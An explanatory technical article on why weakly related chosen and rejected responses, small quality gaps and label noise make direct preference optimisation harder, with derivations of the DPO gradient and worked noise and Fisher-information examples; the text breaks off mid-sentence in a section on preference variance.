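# Why weak correlations between chosen and rejected responses make preference optimisation harder

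## Preference pairs and the three meanings of a weak correlation

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A developer collects two responses to a prompt and labels the better one *chosen* and the other *rejected*. The prompt and its two responses form a *preference pair*. Training then shifts the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Comparisons are useful because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

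What a model can learn from a preference pair depends on how the two responses differ. Since 2024, several researchers have argued that many pairs are poor training data because their responses are so unrelated that accidental differences obscure the useful ones. One version of this argument describes the problem as a "weak correlation" between the responses. That phrase covers at least three different defects, and a pair can have any one of them without the others.

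### Where pairs come from

The most direct source is human judgement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure, which is to sample two responses from the fine-tuned model, show both to a person and record which one the person prefers. One dataset the paper uses, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two model-written responses and a human label. Sometimes people also write responses. In the dataset described in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the chosen response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs, and a changing set of language models wrote the rejected responses.

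Human labels are expensive, so many developers have a language model, called a judge model, score the responses instead. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the widely used *UltraFeedback* dataset this way. For each of about 64,000 prompts, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, collected one response from each, and had GPT-4 score the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response to the same prompt then form a preference pair.

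Developers can also drop the judge and label the responses by which model is stronger. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, takes every chosen response for its reasoning model from Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and every rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did the same with models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They concede that the smaller model will occasionally give the better answer, in which case the label is wrong.

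Finally, both responses can come from the model that is about to be trained. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a model that works in Japanese and English. Its developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had a judge model score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and paired the highest with the lowest. They kept a pair only if the top score was above 6, the scores differed by at least 2 points, and neither final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Together with a separate set of safety prompts, this left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of their two models.

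In most of these recipes, each response is written without reference to the other, partly for convenience. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that human labels cost far more than extra responses, so it makes sense to generate many responses and then choose which to compare. Four responses give six possible pairs. Developers can also reuse a dataset of responses from outside models for any new model without sampling or labelling again, as Huang and Goyal (2025) note in *DCRM*.

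Cui and colleagues wanted dissimilar responses, so they picked models of different families and sizes. Any one family's style would then turn up in both good and bad answers, and a model trained on the whole dataset should learn not to use style as a guide to quality. This is a serious argument for writing responses independently. The complaint about weak correlation does not refute it, because that complaint concerns what a model can learn from a single pair, not how style is balanced across a dataset.

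### From a comparison to a loss

To train on pairs, a developer needs a rule that connects "better" with numbers. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a reward, a number for how good it is, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

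Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Rewards of 2 and 1 give the higher-reward response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and so do rewards of 102 and 101, because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards.

Older methods fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trained the language model against it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the reward model, which they called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The penalised problem has a known solution: the best model takes the starting model's probabilities and reweights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Turning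 this round expresses the reward through the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, depends on the prompt alone. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

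$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected one is $y_l$ ("losing"). The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives a response probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The change in a response's log probability since training began is $s(y)$. The *implicit margin* $m$ measures how far training has raised the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Training lowers the loss by widening this margin.

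Suppose, for example, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Training starts with a model identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Some steps later, the trained model gives the two responses log probabilities of −37 and −41. The chosen response has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the margin is 0.1 × (3 + 3) = 0.6 and the loss falls to about 0.44.

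The loss has no term for how much better the chosen response was or for whether the two responses are similar. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, however large the difference in quality. Whatever makes one pair more instructive than another must come from the texts themselves.

### The original claim

The phrase "weak correlations" comes from *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (August 2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Jiang, Huang and colleagues argue that the correlation between the two responses can be weak because developers usually produce them "without mutual visibility". The differences are then "often superficial", matters of style or other irrelevant variation. Training may then focus on these small differences, and the gradients (the directions in which each pair pushes the model's parameters)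 become less informative. They propose having a language model rewrite the rejected response into a better one that stays close to it.

By a "weak correlation" between two responses, Jiang and colleagues mean, in practice, that the texts are far apart. When they sort pairs by closeness, they use edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. In statistics, correlation describes two quantities that rise and fall together over many cases. Two pieces of text have no correlation in that sense, and Jiang and colleagues don't compute one.

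Which pairs count as more similar depends on the measure. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the two responses shared, as a percentage of all the tokens in either. The average was 39 per cent when both responses came from the same model, 24 per cent when a stronger model wrote the chosen one, and 18 per cent when both came from a mixed pool of other models. But by edit distance in characters, the pairs from the mixed pool were slightly closer than those from a single model, at 1,203 against 1,258.

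The first step of the argument therefore holds only as a tendency. Jiang and colleagues found an exception in their own data. For question answering and mathematics, they used the textbook answer as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. The model wrote each attempt without the answer in its context, but it had already trained on those textbook answers, so some attempts came out very close to them. The researchers had to discard 31 per cent of the question-answering data and 43 per cent of the mathematics data because the "rejected" response was already good enough.

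Similarity between the chosen and rejected responses did not help by itself either. In one control, Jiang and colleagues produced the rejected response by having the model continue the opening of the chosen one, which guarantees some shared text. Accuracy on question answering was 60.9 per cent, against 61.3 for ordinary DPO. They sensibly conclude that the correlation has to be "informative", but in doing so they concede that resemblance between the two texts was never quite their aim.

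### Three conditions under one name

It helps to give the separate defects separate names.

In a *weakly related pair*, the two responses were written independently and share little wording, structure or content. This is a property of the texts, so we can establish it without knowing which response is better.

A pair has a *small quality gap* when a person, judge model or reward model gives its two responses nearly equal scores.

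Huang and Goyal divide the differences between the responses in a pair into those a developer wants the model to learn (the *wanted difference*) and those that are irrelevant to the task or would teach it the wrong behaviour (the *irrelevant difference*), such as style, length or choice of example. A pair has the last defect when the irrelevant difference makes up all or most of the contrast.

Suppose the prompt is "How far away is the Moon?" and the developer wants to teach factual accuracy. A judge model scores overall quality out of 10. The four pairs below and their scores are invented.

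| Defect | Chosen response | Rejected response | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Moon is about 384,000 km away. | The Moon is about 150,000 km away. | 9 and 2 |
| Weakly related pair | Roughly 384,000 km, on average. | Nobody can know, because light never crosses empty space. | 9 and 1 |
| Small quality gap | The Moon is about 384,000 km away. | The Moon is about 380,000 km away. | 9 and 8 |
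| Irrelevant difference | The Moon is about 384,000 km away. Glad to help! | The Moon is about 384,000 km away. Look it up next time. | 9 and 4 |

In the weakly related pair, the responses have no words in common, and the quality gap is wide because one is entirely true and the other entirely false. In the pair with the small quality gap, the responses differ by a single figure. This difference is exactly what the developer cares about, but it is very small. In the pair with the irrelevant difference, the responses are similar and the judge clearly prefers one, but both are equally accurate, so the model can learn only politeness from the comparison.

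That last pair works only because the judge's scoring criteria differ from the developer's goal. If the judge had scored accuracy alone, both responses would have received a 9 and the pair would have had no quality gap. This mismatch is common because most judges score general helpfulness or an average of several qualities. A large score gap therefore does not prove that a pair teaches the intended behaviour.

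The weakly related pair is also artificial because its responses are one sentence long. Two independent 400-word answers will almost certainly differ in layout, tone and choice of examples as well, so weakly related pairs in real data usually contain irrelevant differences. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where the two responses are different people's replies to the same Reddit post. They describe this as a credit assignment problem, because the label marks one reply as better without showing which of the many differences made it better. This is probably why Jiang and colleagues could move so easily from "written in isolation" to "superficial".

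A pair can more easily be close without having a large quality gap, as measurements by Huang and Goyal show. They sampled five responses per prompt from a model and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. Pairs from Gemma-2-9B were closer in wording than pairs from the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, with an average edit distance of 370 tokens against 434. Their quality gap was also less than half as large, at 0.017 against 0.042 on the reward model's scale. A developer who selected only for closeness would have chosen the Gemma pairs and lost most of the quality gap.

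Some developers already treat these separately when they filter data. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains a model to reframe how people explain events to themselves, requires a minimum score difference of 0.5 to avoid weak or noisy pairs, and has a second filter that discards near-duplicates whose wording overlaps by more than 95 per cent. The LLM-jp-4 developers combine their minimum score gap with the limit on relative length, which removes one common irrelevant difference. Neither set of filters requires the two responses in a pair to be related.

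## How the difference between two responses becomes a training gradient

A model learns from a preference pair through the gradient of the loss, which lists the slope of the loss for each parameter. A training step moves the parameters a short distance down those slopes. The gradient for DPO can be derived in a few lines, and it shows where the information in a pair comes from.

### The weight and the difference

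The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin. Its slope with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model stays frozen, so the margin changes with the parameters only through the two log probabilities under the model in training. Multiplying the slopes gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\, g, \qquad w = \sigma(-m), \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

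The weight $w$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the difference $g$ is a vector with one entry per parameter. A training step on the pair moves the parameters along $g$, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

The weight falls as the margin grows. In the earlier example, training had widened the margin to 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.35. If the model has moved the wrong way on a pair, the margin is negative and the weight is above 0.5, so DPO concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make the model's output degenerate.

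At the start of training, though, every margin is 0, so every pair has the same weight, $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, however large its quality gap. The first gradient should therefore be proportional to β. Kruzhilov (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, using four values of β, the largest 20 times the smallest. The size of the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2 per cent.

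How quickly the weights move away from 0.5 depends on the settings. We can calculate weights of 0.49 for β = 0.0025 and 0.27 for β = 0.075 from the average margins that Kruzhilov measured on held-out pairs after one pass through the data. *TSO* (2024), a paper on training a model with its own responses, reports a steeper fall. The weight was barely above zero for the last two-thirds of an ordinary DPO run, and replacing the reference model with the current model reset it to 0.5. These later weights reflect what the model has already learned from the pairs, while what it can learn from them depends on $g$.

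### What cancels in the difference

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. If two responses open with the same sentence, the terms for that sentence cancel in $g$. After the first differing word, the contexts differ, so a phrase that appears later in both responses contributes similar but not identical gradients, which mostly cancel.

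Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, study this subtraction in a simplified model of DPO, in which every response has a fixed list of features and training adjusts one coefficient per feature. If both responses have the same value for a feature, the pair has no effect on its coefficient. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. The correct program returns `max(xs)`. One wrong program returns `min(xs)`, and another returns `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. Suppose the first feature is +1 for choosing the maximum and −1 for choosing the minimum, and the second is 1 if the program has the mistaken floor of zero:

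| Rejected program | Chosen features | Rejected features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `min(xs)` | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| `max(0, max(xs))` | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |

The pair with `min(xs)` trains the model to choose the maximum. Both programs in the closer pair already do that, so this pair trains the model only against the floor of zero. Which pair is more useful depends on the mistake the model tends to make. A close pair targets a narrow mistake, so it helps only if the model still makes that mistake.

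We can divide $g$ in the same way for any pair. One part, the wanted difference, points in the direction that improves the intended behaviour. The rest is the irrelevant difference. (A wrong label reverses the sign of both.) Take one irrelevant feature, such as formality, and let $A$ be its value in the chosen response and $B$ its value in the rejected one. The pair pushes the model by $A - B$ on this feature, and over many pairs that push has variance

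$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

If $A$ and $B$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of $A - B$ is $2(1-\rho)$. Here ρ is a correlation in the statistical sense, between the values of a feature in chosen and rejected responses across a dataset. If formal chosen responses usually come with equally formal rejected ones, ρ is close to 1 and the pushes on formality are small. Medical researchers use the same identity when they measure each patient before and after a treatment instead of comparing two separate groups of patients. Whatever is particular to a patient appears in both measurements and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

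For responses written independently, ρ = 0 is a reasonable starting assumption. Cai and colleagues show that, at the start of training, the log-probability gradients of responses sampled from the reference model average zero for every prompt, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one and the model can't make all of them likelier at once. Two independent samples from the reference model therefore have uncorrelated gradients on any feature that doesn't influence the label, even when the shared prompt makes them similar, as when two answers to a legal question are both formal. This guarantee does not extend to responses from other models. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that the gradients of different responses' scores are nearly at right angles, as random vectors with that many entries would be, and report that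 the measured correlation was negative on average. Their assumption is plausible for unrelated responses, but it can't hold for two that share most of their words.

### A worked example

Suppose the responses have 100 irrelevant features, each with variance 1, and that every pair has a wanted difference of 1. Assume for now that the irrelevant differences average zero. The *gradient noise*, the part of the update that varies from pair to pair and does not point towards the wanted behaviour, then has a total variance of $100 \times 2(1-\rho)$ for a single pair. Averaging over $n$ pairs divides this by $n$ and leaves the wanted difference as it was. The noise equals the signal when

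$$n = \frac{2(1-\rho) \times 100}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the size of the wanted difference.

| Correlation ρ | Wanted difference $d$ | Noise variance per pair | Pairs until noise equals signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 20 | 222 |

In the best case, where the wanted difference doesn't shrink, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 cuts the number of pairs needed from 200 to 20. In the last row, making the responses more alike also shrinks the wanted difference to 0.3, and the developer needs about 222 pairs, more than with unrelated responses. Because $d$ is squared, cutting the wanted difference and the noise variance by the same proportion increases the number of pairs needed. Related responses need fewer pairs than unrelated ones only while $d$ is above $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is about 0.32 at a correlation of 0.9 and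 0.71 at a correlation of 0.5.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) calls the number in the last column the gradient noise scale. It is the total variance of the gradients from single examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The paper proposes it as a guide to batch size, the number of examples averaged before each step. Below the noise scale, increasing the batch size speeds up progress per step nearly proportionally. Well above it, extra examples add almost nothing.

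A real training run doesn't necessarily need 200 pairs per step. Noise from small batches also averages out over successive steps. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the largest batch that did no harm to two language models during pretraining, and found that the noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. They point out that the theory assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in all directions, neither of which is realistic for language models. The example is safer as a comparison between datasets. With everything else equal, a correlation of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the noise variance.

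### When the irrelevant difference has an average

Training on more pairs cancels out irrelevant differences only if those differences average zero. Suppose every chosen response is 50 words longer than the rejected one. The two lengths are perfectly correlated and their difference has zero variance, but every pair still pushes the model towards longer answers. A high correlation reduces variation around the average difference but doesn't change the average.

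In the model that Cai and colleagues use, the first update over a whole dataset depends only on the average difference between chosen and rejected features, so any unwanted difference that remains in the average also enters the update. If each of the 100 irrelevant features in the worked example has an average difference of 0.1, together they add a component of squared length $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. This is as large as the wanted difference, so the average gradient points 45 degrees away from the wanted direction. Ten thousand more pairs would not change this, because the unwanted component is now a bias rather than noise that averages out.

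Cui and colleagues used many different models to balance this average. Making the two responses in each pair more similar mainly reduces the variance. It also removes the bias on any feature that the two responses share exactly, but it doesn't remove a constant difference between them.

### Size, variance and direction

In the worked example, the size of a pair's gradient is a poor guide to how informative the pair is. The typical length of $g$ is $\sqrt{1 + 200}$, or about 14, for an unrelated pair, and $\sqrt{1 + 20}$, or about 4.6, for a pair with ρ = 0.9 and the same wanted difference. The unrelated pair's gradient is about three times as long, but it lies about 86 degrees from the wanted direction, compared with 77 degrees for the related pair. A gradient at 90 degrees would make no progress. Jiang and colleagues can therefore be right that weak correlations make gradients less informative,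 even if those gradients are larger.

Kruzhilov notes that the gradient norm (the gradient's length) in a training log describes a whole batch, after the gradients of individual pairs have partly cancelled each other. A small logged norm can therefore come from small differences within each pair or from large differences that point in conflicting directions. The norm can also fall while the differences grow, as in Kruzhilov's run with β = 0.075. In one pass through the data, the reconstructed size of the batch's average difference rose from about 240 to about 370, but the logged norm fell, mainly because the weight was falling. Optimisers such as AdamW scale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which partly hides such changes.

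Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample pairs of responses to one prompt and calculate the variance, across the pairs, of the probability that the model prefers one response to the other. They prove that the length of the average gradient for that prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. They conclude that a prompt whose responses are all about equally good can produce only small updates.

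That conclusion can fail at the start of training, when the model's implied preference is exactly one half for every pair. The variance is then zero, so the bound would force the average gradient to be zero too. But with labels from a person or a judge model, the first gradient is half of β times the average of $g$, which is generally not zero. For practical use, Guo and colleagues calculate the variance from a separate reward model and add an error term for the disagreement between that reward model and the model in training. Early on, when the model in training has no preferences yet, this term can be large, which makes the bound loose. The bound is also only an upper limit on the gradient's size, so a prompt with high variance may still give a gradient that points the wrong way.

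Some experimental evidence suggests that a larger gradient is not always more useful. Cai and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on pairs that differed only in the source of the rejected response, and measured the average gradient that each source's rejected responses produced at the start of training. Responses from the original 14-billion-parameter model gave a slightly larger average gradient than responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model (2.28 against 2.12), but training with the smaller model's responses produced a model that was better at programming. In their theory, a source's score is how far its responses move the first update towards better task performance, minus any movement away from it. This is the quantity that matters, but no one can observe it directly, because that would require knowing in advance which direction improves performance.

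### A proposed split of the variance

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and try to trace gradient noise to two separate causes. For the average of $wg$ over a batch of $B$ pairs, their decomposition is

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{1}{B}\Big( \mathbb{E}[w]^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(\mathrm{Var}[g]) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g \rVert^2\big]\, \mathrm{Var}[w] \Big)$$

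$\mathrm{Tr}(\mathrm{Var}[g])$ is the sum of the variances of the entries of $g$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The first term is large when the differences vary from pair to pair, and the second is large when the weights vary.

Li and colleagues attribute the first term to "prompt complexity", which they measure by sampling ten responses to a prompt, calculating how predictable each one is to another language model, and taking the spread of the results. They attribute the second term to "pairwise distinguishability" (PD), their name for the quality gap, which they define as the absolute difference between the judge's two scores.

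The algebra holds exactly if $w$ and $g$ are independent, but they are not quite, because the weight depends on the margin and the margin comes from the same differences that make up $g$. The argument for independence rests on the low correlation between prompt complexity and PD, which was 0.12 on the UltraFeedback dataset. Both of those are measures of difficulty, so their correlation doesn't establish anything about $w$ and $g$. Still, the researchers put the neglected terms at less than 8 per cent of the total variance in their experiments, so the approximation may be good enough.

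Li and colleagues' explanation of the second term is harder to accept. They say that when two responses are of similar quality, the margin fluctuates near zero, so the weight varies widely between values near 0 and 1. But a margin near zero gives a weight near one half. With their setting of β = 0.1, if training has changed the log-probability gap between the two responses by up to 1 in either direction, the weight lies between 0.475 and 0.525. The gap would have to change by 22 to bring the weight down to 0.1. At the start of training, all the weights are equal and the second term is exactly zero.

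A weaker version of the claim has some merit, because the logistic function is steepest at zero, so a given spread of margins produces more variation in the weights there than further out. But margins with a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero still give weights with a standard deviation of only about 0.12. The second term would then be only about 6 per cent as large as the first, if the differences largely average out across pairs. Weights vary widely when the model has already separated some pairs but not others, and a small quality gap does not cause that by itself.

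For evidence, Li and colleagues trained a model with standard DPO on UltraFeedback for one pass and recorded the variance of the gradient norm in nine groups of pairs. The values are in units of $10^{-4}$, with the labels as they printed them:

| | Low PD | Mid PD | High PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low prompt complexity | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| Medium prompt complexity | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| High prompt complexity | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

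The variance rises along both axes, by a factor of 5.4 from one corner to the opposite one. Whether this agrees with the theory depends on what "high PD" means. By definition, it means a large difference in scores, and so a clear preference. Gradients would then vary more when the preference is clear, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. But when the researchers build their grid, they rank the pairs by difficulty, and a high rank means an ambiguous preference. If "high PD" refers to this rank, the table agrees with the theory.

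The appendix treats high-PD pairs as clear in its proof, but its count of pairs per group puts the ambiguous ones in the highest-numbered column. The second reading is more likely because the researchers present the table as confirmation of their argument, but the direction of the quality gap's effect remains uncertain.

Under either reading, the table is a weak test of the formula, because it reports the variance of the gradient's length, while the formula concerns the variance of the whole vector. If gradients had equal length but were scattered in all directions, the table would show zero variance even though the gradients were almost pure noise. The figures also don't separate the contribution of the weights from that of the differences.

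The rows are more useful for the argument about weak correlation. They sort prompts by complexity, meaning how much the model's sampled responses to a prompt vary. Two independent responses to a complex prompt probably differ in many irrelevant ways. The variance of the gradient norm roughly tripled from the least complex prompts to the most complex in every PD group, as we would expect if unrelated responses add noise. Longer responses could produce the same pattern, since summing over more tokens tends to give a larger gradient. Li and colleagues list response length among the factors their grid may not capture.

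## Small quality gaps and unreliable labels

The calculations so far assumed that every label is correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels become less reliable as the quality gap shrinks. Let Δ be the difference in reward between the better response and the worse one. A labeller picks the better response with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, so about 12 per cent of labels mark the worse response as chosen at Δ = 2, and about 45 per cent do at Δ = 0.2.

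### How much one label reveals

Let $Y$ be +1 when the labeller picks the better response and −1 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \tanh(\Delta/2), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y) = 1 - \tanh^2(\Delta/2), \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \sinh^2(\Delta/2)$$

The last quantity is the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one label. For the average of $n$ independent labels, it is $n \sinh^2(\Delta/2)$. When this reaches 4, the expected average label is two standard errors above zero, a common rough threshold for telling a real preference from chance.

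| Reward gap Δ | Chance of picking the better response | Average label | Squared signal-to-noise ratio | Comparisons to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 399 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.064 | 63 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.27 | 15 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.38 | 3 |

For small gaps, the number of comparisons is close to $16/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap quadruples that number. Most preference datasets have one label per pair.

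These figures assume a careful labeller. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a reliability weight, the probability that its label matches the true preference. In the paper's model, reversing 10 per cent of labels at random multiplies the average label by 0.8. The number of comparisons needed then rises from 399 to about 625 at Δ = 0.2, and from 3 to about 7 at Δ = 2.

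Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on finding the reversed labels afterwards. If we know the true gap and start with even odds that a particular label is reversed, the best possible guess is still wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, which is 45 per cent at Δ = 0.2. To identify every reversed label among $n$ pairs, each with one annotation, the gaps must be at least about $\log n$. For 60,000 pairs that is 11, and at that gap a careful labeller would pick the worse response about once in 60,000 comparisons.

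A judge model's errors may be consistent biases rather than random noise. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again doesn't help. The judge's scores also have their own scale, so a difference of one point out of ten is not a reward gap of 1.

### One label moves the model by the full difference

Let $h$ be the log-probability gradient of the better response minus that of the worse one. A correct label gives the pair a difference $g = h$, and a wrong label gives $g = -h$. If $m$ is the implicit margin of the better response over the worse one, averaging over both possible labels gives an expected training step proportional to

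$$\beta\,\big(p - \sigma(m)\big)\,h$$

At the start, $m = 0$ and the expected step is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tanh(\Delta/2)\,h$, so a smaller gap $\Delta$ gives a smaller step. The step becomes zero once the margin $m$ equals $\Delta$.

With only one label per pair, however, the model takes a step of $+\tfrac{\beta}{2}h$ or $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}h$, never the expected step. Both steps have the same length whatever the gap. At Δ = 0.2, the expected step is a tenth as long as either of them, so 99 per cent of the squared length is noise. At Δ = 2, noise makes up 42 per cent. If 100 pairs with a gap of 0.2 all had the same $h$, about 55 would push the model the right way and 45 the wrong way. The expected result is 10 net steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 10.

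Label noise compounds the noise from irrelevant differences. In the earlier worked example, 200 pairs of unrelated responses were enough for the signal to equal the noise if every label was correct. When labels are drawn with a reward gap of 2, this takes about 345 pairs, and with a gap of 0.2 it takes about 20,000. The last figure is usually an underestimate, because the calculation keeps the wanted difference at 1, while responses of nearly equal quality usually have a smaller one.

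We should therefore be careful with the common explanation that small gaps produce small gradients. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, for a model that plans delivery routes. As training progresses, the model's sampled routes become similar in length, which they say leads to "vanishing gradients". To counter this, they improve some of the model's routes with a simple search procedure and use each improved route as the chosen one. This may well help, but the DPO loss contains no term for the difference in route length. The gradient vanishes only if the two routes are nearly identical or the implicit margin has already grown large. Their labels are also exact, because a program measures each route, so a small gap doesn't cause the label noise that it causes when people compare essays.

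### The statistical case for near-ties

Statisticians have a serious objection to discarding close comparisons. When the goal is to estimate what people value, a comparison with an obvious winner adds almost no information, because its result was predictable. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

The usual measure here is Fisher information, which describes how precisely data determine an unknown parameter. With enough data, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the total information. Suppose reward depends on a single feature through an unknown parameter $a$, and the two responses differ by $u$ on that feature. The reward gap is $au$, and one comparison contributes

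$$I = p(1-p)\,u^2, \qquad p = \sigma(au)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the outcome when we score it as 0 or 1. It is largest at a tie, where it equals 0.25. For a fixed feature difference, the closest comparison is therefore the most informative, which seems to contradict the argument above.

The difficulty is that the feature difference is usually not fixed. With only one feature, a small gap comes from a small difference. Set $a = 1$, so that the gap and the feature difference are the same number:

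| Gap and feature difference | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.021 |

A comparison gives the most information at a gap of about 2.4, where $\Delta \tanh(\Delta/2) = 2$ and the labeller picks the better response about 92 per cent of the time. It gives about 44 times as much information as a comparison at a gap of 0.2.

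For small gaps, the two calculations agree almost exactly. At a gap of 0.2, the estimate of $a$ needs about 404 comparisons to be two standard errors from zero, close to the 399 found from the label alone. The calculations differ at wide gaps. When Δ = 8, one label is enough to tell which response is better, but it hardly helps to establish whether $a$ is 1 or 2, because the better response would win almost every time with either value. A developer who only wants to know which way to push the model therefore loses little by using very wide gaps, but moderate gaps are better for learning how strongly people weigh a feature.

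When reward depends on several features, some near-ties are still informative. Two answers can have about equal rewards because one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Their features differ a lot, so comparing them shows how people trade accuracy against clarity. Two answers that differ by one trivial word are also nearly tied, but the model would learn little from that pair, however many labels it had.

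The ideal feature difference is $2.4/a$, so the best comparison also depends on $a$, the parameter the developer is trying to learn. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) uses the term "local optimality" for a choice of comparisons that depends on unknown parameters. In practice, a developer has to start with a rough estimate of $a$ and revise it as labels arrive.

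Shen and colleagues do this for reward models. In each round, their method uses the current reward model to estimate $p$ for every candidate pair, then picks a batch that makes the determinant of the total information matrix large. Statisticians call this D-optimal design, and it favours batches that cover many directions of feature difference over batches that repeat one. Shen and colleagues say they want comparisons with "moderate reward differences".

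They tested eight methods of choosing which comparisons to label, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts and responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A stronger reward model supplied the labels. The two D-optimal variants gave more accurate rankings of test responses than the alternatives, including the rule that picks the closest ties and the rule that picks the widest gaps. Their results also varied less between runs.

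When the researchers allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, the closest-tie rule improved more than any other method. This is probably because tied responses to the same prompt are often similar, while tied responses to different prompts can differ in many features. The experiment measured the quality of reward models, not of language models trained with DPO, so it supports the theory of informative comparisons more directly than it supports any particular method of preference optimisation.

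### Preference variance

Guo and colleagues apply a related idea to whole prompts. To estimate a prompt's preference variance, the spread of preference probabilities across pairs of responses, they sample five responses, score them with a separate reward model and calculate

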